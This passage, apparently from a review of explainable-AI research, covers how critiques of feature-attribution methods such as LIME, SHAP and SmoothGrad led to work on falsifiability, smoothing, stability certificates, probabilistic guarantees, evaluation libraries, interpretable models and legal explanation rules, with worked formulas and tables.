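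Exploratory work doesn't have to start with a hypothesis. Ribeiro's team found the suspicious word "Posting" by looking at LIME's output, then counted how often it occurred in each class of the training data. An engineer who had to state a hypothesis before opening a heatmap would probably miss problems nobody had thought of. Leavitt and Morcos allow for this, since they call intuition essential and accept that a method can suggest a hypothesis for other methods to test. The requirement for a hypothesis applies when a researcher turns an observation into a claim about the model.

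Testing hypotheses after they are generated can eliminate many of them. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers used several exploratory tools to generate hypotheses about how language-model agents change during training. They then asked another language model to judge which of two text samples came from later in training, with and without the help of a hypothesis. One source of hypotheses was a language model that summarised the agents' text. Only 21% of its hypotheses were both interpretable and useful for this task, the lowest share of the three sources compared.

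### Causal and mechanistic methods by the same standard

The position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) applies this standard to newer methods. Causal and mechanistic interpretability researchers try to identify the internal parts of a network that produce a behaviour, often by altering those parts and observing the output, rather than scoring input features. Lee's team thinks this work comes closer to what Leavitt and Morcos asked for, because its hypotheses more often make predictions that an intervention could contradict. But they find three common failures. Altering a feature often affects several behaviours instead of one. The same intervention may work on one input and fail on a similar one. And several features may appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to decide which one does.

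Much of their evidence concerns sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. In one case, researchers used chat-formatted text to find a feature for refusing requests, but the feature failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

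Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new behaviour:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention | no | no | no |
| Probing | maybe | yes | maybe |

Concept bottleneck models base their predictions on expert-defined concepts, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray, so an expert can correct a concept and see the prediction change. Probing trains a small model to detect a concept in a network's activations. No family gets a "yes" in every column, although these ratings are the team's judgement, not experimental results.

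The paper sometimes treats a claim that failed as one that couldn't be tested. The claim about the refusal feature led to a prediction about web text that turned out to be wrong, as can happen with any falsifiable claim. It would stop being falsifiable if researchers redefined the feature so that the failure no longer counted. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds this weakness in the popular idea that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. In its weak form, the hypothesis covers only "some" features, so a defender can exclude any counterexample afterwards. The survey recommends testing the claim for one named feature in a particular model, layer and dataset.

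Lee's team gives an example of a prediction that can distinguish between two explanations that fit the same data. Suppose a translation model has a neuron that produces masculine words in Spanish, and in its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Sentences like those in the training data can't show whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men, but a sentence about a female doctor can, because the neuron should be active if it responds to doctors and inactive if it responds to men.

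## How the critiques changed research and practice

After the critiques, researchers smoothed explanations, proved guarantees and built tools for routine evaluation. Some stopped using attributions to explain models. Many of these researchers cited the critiques, but the critiques may not have prompted their work.

### Smoothing the explanation

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an input, was not a response to the critiques. Kindermans and colleagues had already included it in their 2017 tests. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) later gave a theory of why it makes explanations more stable, and cites work by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, Ghorbani's team and Slack's team among its reasons for studying robustness. The paper somewhat loosely credits Ghorbani's and Dombrowski's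 teams with showing that LIME and SHAP may not be robust, although both teams had tested gradient-based methods.

The paper compares SmoothGrad with C-LIME, a simplified LIME for continuous features. C-LIME adds normally distributed noise to the input, queries the model on the noisy copies and fits an unweighted linear function to the outputs. If both methods use noise with standard deviation σ, then with unlimited samples they return the same scores:

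φᵢ = average of ∂f/∂xᵢ over the noisy copies = cov(f(a), aᵢ) / σ²

where a is a noisy copy of the input and cov is the covariance. A method that needs the model's internals and a method that only queries it therefore converge on one answer. For the pay example, x₁ · x₂ at (2, 3), that answer is (3, 2) whatever the noise. It equals the plain gradient, because the gradient of this function changes at a constant rate and the noise averages out.

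Smoothing makes a difference where the gradient jumps, as it does for max(x₁, x₂):

| Noise σ | Scores at (1.00, 0.99) | Scores at (0.99, 1.00) | Change in scores ÷ change in input | Scores at (1.00, 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 | (1, 0) |
| 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) | 5.6 | (1.00, 0.00) |
| 1 | (0.503, 0.497) | (0.497, 0.503) | 0.56 | (0.64, 0.36) |

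Agarwal and colleagues prove a general limit on this ratio. If the model's gradient is never longer than G, they state that the smoothed scores change by at most

G / (2σ)

times the change in the input. Doubling the noise halves the limit, and the number of features doesn't affect it. The constant seems to be too small, however. For max(x₁, x₂), G is 1, so with σ = 0.1 the limit would be 5, but the ratio in the table is 5.6. Two gradients can point in opposite directions and so differ by up to 2G, and allowing for this gives a limit of G/σ. The conclusion that more noise makes the scores steadier still holds.

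The last column of the table shows the drawback of smoothing. At (1.00, 0.50), x₂ has no effect on the output unless it doubles, yet with σ = 1 it receives 36% of the credit. Smoothing blurs any detail finer than the noise. If a model's output ripples with wavelength w as a feature changes, averaging multiplies the ripple's gradient by exp(−2π²σ²/w²), which removes over 99% of it when σ is half a wavelength. This helps if the ripple is an accident of training, but it also hides a real difference in how the model treats people on either side of a narrow threshold.

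These limits also assume unlimited samples. To guarantee a given accuracy, SmoothGrad needs a number of samples that grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while C-LIME needs a number that grows slightly faster than the number of features. With a 5% chance of failure and everything else fixed, going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies SmoothGrad's requirement by about 1.9 and C-LIME's by about 190. In experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than the theory requires, and SmoothGrad needed fewer than C-LIME. With small samples, less noise made the explanations steadier because the averages converged faster, although in the limit less noise should make them less steady.

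Users of the standard LIME software can't rely on the result for C-LIME, because C-LIME leaves out LIME's weights, its penalty on large coefficients and its sorting of features into quartiles. The sorting alone can make LIME's explanations change abruptly, however smooth the model is.

### Guaranteeing the prediction

Other researchers wanted to prove that an explanation was stable, and several of them redefined "stability" to do so. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, reduce an attribution to a selection of features, such as the 25% of image patches with the highest SHAP scores. They set all other patches to zero and give the masked image to the classifier. They call the explanation stable if restoring more patches doesn't change the classifier's label. This is a property of the prediction given the selected features,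 and it doesn't measure how close two attributions are.

In their opening example, an image classifier labels a photograph "goldfish" and gives the same label when it is given only the selected quarter of the image. Restoring one more patch changes the label to "axolotl".

The bank that approves anyone with a guarantor or collateral shows how much the two meanings differ. For an applicant who has both, "guarantor" is a stable selection because adding the collateral doesn't change the approval, and "collateral" is stable for the same reason. A method could select "guarantor" for this applicant and "collateral" for her nearly identical neighbour, and both explanations would count as stable even though they share no features. Conversely, a method that always selected the same irrelevant feature would never vary, but revealing more features could easily change the decision. Selecting every feature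 is trivially stable, since there are none left to add.

Xue's team cites Ghorbani and colleagues when it calls feature-attribution explanations brittle. Ghorbani's team had shown that a heatmap can change while the prediction stays the same. Xue's team took up the concern about fragile explanations more than this specific problem.

#### How the certificate works

Checking stability directly is infeasible. If an explanation includes 16 of an image's 64 patches, the other 48 can be restored in any combination, which gives 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, masked images to test. Xue and colleagues avoid this check by changing the classifier. Their method, multiplicative smoothing, makes many copies of an input, keeps each feature in a copy with probability λ, sets the others to zero, and averages the classifier's outputs over the copies.

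Now restore one more patch. It makes a difference only in the copies that keep it, which are a fraction λ of the total. Each class probability lies between 0 and 1, so the average can change by at most λ. Restoring r patches changes it by at most λr. In the worst case, the leading class loses that much and the runner-up gains it, so the label is safe for additions up to

r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2λ)

where p₁ and p₂ are the smoothed probabilities of the two leading classes for the selected patches. If these are 0.7 and 0.1, and λ is 1/8, then r is 2.4, and nobody can change the label by adding one or two patches. With λ at 1/2, r is 0.6, which guarantees nothing.

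Adding random noise, the usual way to smooth a classifier, doesn't work here. It would make some of the zeros in the mask nonzero, so the classifier would receive information from patches the explanation had left out.

Averaging over every possible mask would take 2ⁿ evaluations for n features, but the proof doesn't require the features to be masked independently. The researchers therefore assign each feature a position on a circle, spin the circle, and keep the features that land in an arc of length λ. With 64 possible spins, 64 evaluations give the exact average, so these certificates contain no sampling noise, though the classifier takes 64 times as long to run.

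#### How large the certificates are

The guarantees are small, since even if the smoothed classifier is completely certain, the formula allows at most 1/(2λ) added patches, or four out of 64 when λ is 1/8. The team tested the method on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a Vision Transformer, an image classifier that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. According to a post on the researchers' blog, DebugML, about 20% of the photographs met two conditions at λ = 1/8: the selected patches alone produced the original label, and the certificate covered additions of at least 1% of the image. One patch is about 1.6% of an image, so the second condition requires a guarantee for only about one added patch.

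The explanations were probably more robust than the certificates guaranteed. When the team searched for harmful additions on 250 photographs, it often found none until it had changed up to half of the image. A failed search doesn't prove that no harmful additions exist, but the gap between the search results and the certified guarantees is wide. The team also certified removals of patches from the full image, and those guarantees were larger because the classifier sees more of the picture and is more confident.

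Smaller values of λ give larger certificates but delete more of each image, so accuracy falls. It fell most for ResNet50, an older kind of image classifier, and less for the Vision Transformer and for RoBERTa, a language model the team used to classify tweets. Xue's team called the loss of accuracy small, but two years later two of the same researchers co-wrote a paper that called such trade-offs severe.

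The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier. A hospital that wants the guarantee has to use that classifier for its diagnoses and accept any mistakes the deletions cause. The problem of the baseline remains too, because "absent" means "set to zero", so changing how the software encodes an image can change what the classifier receives in place of a missing patch.

#### Replacing "always" with "usually"

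That later paper, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, asks how often additions leave the label unchanged. The stability rate at radius r is the share of all possible additions of up to r features that preserve it. Anyone who can query a classifier can estimate this by making N additions at random and counting. To come within ε of the true rate with probability 1 − δ, it is enough that

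N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 0.1 and a 90% chance of success, N is 150, regardless of the size of the image or the classifier. The classifier needs no smoothing, so estimating the rate does not reduce its accuracy.

The rate can distinguish explanations that look alike. In an example on DebugML, LIME and SHAP selected largely overlapping parts of a photograph. Adding up to two more patches preserved the label 37% of the time for LIME's selection and 76% for SHAP's, a difference far larger than the margin of error.

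Jin and colleagues divided photographs into 196 patches and obtained informative stability rates for adding up to about 100 of them. Multiplicative smoothing with λ = 0.25 can certify at most two added patches. On image classifiers, the patches selected by LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than those selected by the gradient-based methods, and every method did better than random selection. The methods were harder to tell apart on RoBERTa.

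A stability rate of 95% can't replace the stricter guarantee, because the additions that change the label may be exactly the ones that matter, and an adversary would look for those. Jin's team also offers a statistical version of the stricter guarantee, which applies when every randomly sampled addition preserves the label. With 150 samples, it shows with 90% confidence that at most about 1.5% of additions change the label. If 49 of the 196 patches are selected, there are 10,879 ways to add up to two of the others, so as many as 165 could still change the label. The team acknowledges that its certificates are statistical and may not be enough in some high-stakes settings. It also notes that the rate depends on how the user masks features and on the cutoff for selecting them. Its own experiments used square patches and selected the top 25%.

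Mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, often raised the stability rate and reduced accuracy only slightly. The theory partly explains this. If a lower bound on the original classifier's stability rate is 1 − B, the bound for the smoothed classifier is 1 − λB, so smoothing with λ = 0.5 would raise a bound from 0.80 to 0.90. But the proof assumes the distance to the decision boundary stays fixed, and smoothing can shorten it. Suppose a classifier returns 0.9 when one crucial patch is present and 0.1 when it is absent. With λ = 0.5, the smoothed output for an image that includes the patch is 0.5, which is exactly on the boundary. The experiments are therefore better evidence for mild smoothing than the theorem is.

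Some guarantees do concern the attributions themselves. Khan's team proved one for Shapley values, as described earlier. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) provides guarantees for methods that work by removing features, both when the input changes and when the model changes. It explicitly takes up Slack and colleagues' finding that a model can hide its reliance on a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP, and other researchers' observation that the reliance becomes visible again if removed features are given values that fit the remaining ones.

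### Measuring stability as routine

Two open-source libraries from 2022, Quantus and OpenXAI, turn several of the critiques into functions that a programmer can call. Quantus, which evaluates explanations of neural networks, includes the local Lipschitz estimate, Yeh and colleagues' maximum sensitivity, Bhatt and colleagues' measures of faithfulness and complexity, Adebayo's test with random weights and a test of Kindermans's input invariance. OpenXAI supplies datasets, trained models and public leaderboards, and its stability scores are the relative stability measures described earlier. Its creators include Krishna, who led the study of the disagreement problem.

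Libraries make tests easy to run, but users still have to work out which test fits their question. Someone who runs a dozen measures can report only the favourable ones. Smoothed explanations also rank higher on a stability leaderboard, whether or not the user wanted an average over a neighbourhood.

Most of those stability scores compare explanations of neighbouring inputs. A measure from August 2026 deals with the noise between repeated runs. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run a method many times on one input, estimate the distribution of each feature's score, and check how much the distributions overlap. For two distributions p and q, the distance is

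d(p, q) = 1 − (area under the lower of the two curves) / (area under the higher)

The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features whose distributions are all at least a chosen distance apart.

In the earlier example of income and debts, about a third of runs put the two features in the wrong order, and the distance is 0.38. If larger samples reduced the standard deviation of each score from 0.05 to 0.01, the distance would be 0.93, and 1.7% of runs would get the order wrong.

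Conti and colleagues explained 50 records from each of four tabular datasets, with 50 runs per record. They compared LIME, SHAP, random scores and DiCE, which looks for altered inputs that would change the prediction. For a random forest, the results for LIME and SHAP were as follows:

| Dataset | SHAP had the higher k | Tie | LIME had the higher k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
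| Heart disease | 64% | 10% | 26% |
| Mobile | 84% | 12% | 4% |

On the churn and diabetes data, SHAP's scores were nearly identical in every run, so there was no noise to measure. The researchers gave LIME and SHAP the same background data, so the comparison probably misses the variation that Hwang and colleagues found when they drew new background records for each run.

A low k can occur even when the method is accurate. Conti's team showed with synthetic data that k falls when more features share the same range of importance, because their scores lie closer together. If a model relies on two features about equally, an accurate method should have trouble separating them. A high k doesn't establish accuracy either, because a constant explanation can also have a high k. The team proved that an accurate, noise-free method gets the highest possible score, but didn't prove the converse.

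The measure is useful mainly for deciding how much of a ranking to print. Goldwasser and Hooker's tests serve the same purpose and also control the probability of an error, which a threshold on d does not. Conti's approach works with any method whose scores vary, without changes to the method's code, but it needs many runs, and a lender would have to pay for them.

The paper separates three properties that researchers call stability: similar inputs get similar explanations, the label stays the same when the selected features are changed, and the ranking stays the same when the method is rerun. A claim that SHAP is "stable" means little unless it is clear which of these was tested.

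### Changing the tool

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) proposed the more radical remedy of using models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or scores that add up a few points. One of her examples predicts re-arrest from a few rules about age, sex and previous offences, and is about as accurate as the commercial COMPAS risk score.

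Her main objection is to unfaithful explanations rather than unstable ones. She reasons that an explanation that matched a complex model everywhere could replace it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. The argument is strongest against explanations that approximate the model, such as LIME's linear function. Integrated gradients can correctly describe a difference from a baseline without reproducing the whole model. Still, readers who have the formula x₁ · x₂ do not need to choose between the attributions (3, 3) and (2, 3), because they can work out the effect of any change directly.

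A readable model removes disagreement about what the deployed model does, but retraining can still change the model. In the thermometer example, f = x₁ and f = x₂ are both very simple, and a new sample of data could lead a developer to switch from one to the other. Rudin's proposal also suits some data better than others. She finds that simple models often perform as well as complex ones on tables of meaningful features, such as credit records, but a list of rules can't replace a large language model.

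Attribution is also harder for language models that generate text, because they have many outputs to explain. A tweet classifier has one output, but a model that writes a 200-word answer to a 1,000-word prompt has at least 200. Scoring every prompt word for each output produces at least 200,000 scores, and summarizing them requires further choices. The RoBERTa tests described above avoid this problem because they cover only classification, and they concern the stability of the label rather than of the scores.

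Much research on language models instead examines their internal mechanisms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as understanding the computational mechanisms that underlie a network's capabilities. A list of word scores couldn't provide that understanding even if it were perfectly stable, so the critiques of attribution are at most part of the reason researchers turned to studying mechanisms.

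Attribution hasn't disappeared from this research. To find out whether an internal activation matters, researchers can replace its value a with another value a′ and run the model again. Doing so for every activation is slow, so a common shortcut, attribution patching, estimates the effect from the gradient:

change in output ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂f/∂a

This shortcut is closely related to gradient times input and shares its weakness. Where the output has levelled off, the gradient is zero, so the shortcut predicts no change even if replacing an activation would lower the output a lot. Researchers can catch such errors by actually replacing the activations they care about. This measures the replacement's effect on the output, although it may put the model in an internal state it would never reach in use.

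### What the rules ask of an explanation

The law has so far been less specific than the research. The US rules on credit notices give two example methods for choosing the principal reasons, described earlier, and accept any other method that produces "substantially similar" results. A lender that uses SHAP therefore has some reason to compare its output with that of one of the example methods. The rules don't mention repeated runs, but a ranking that changes from run to run could meet the standard one time and miss it the next. Matching one example method also doesn't show which reason is right, because the two methods can disagree.

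The EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't prescribe an attribution method or a stability test, and a company could satisfy the wording by describing its decision procedure without attributions. A company that does provide a ranked list of features has to decide for itself how many runs, baselines and methods to compare first.
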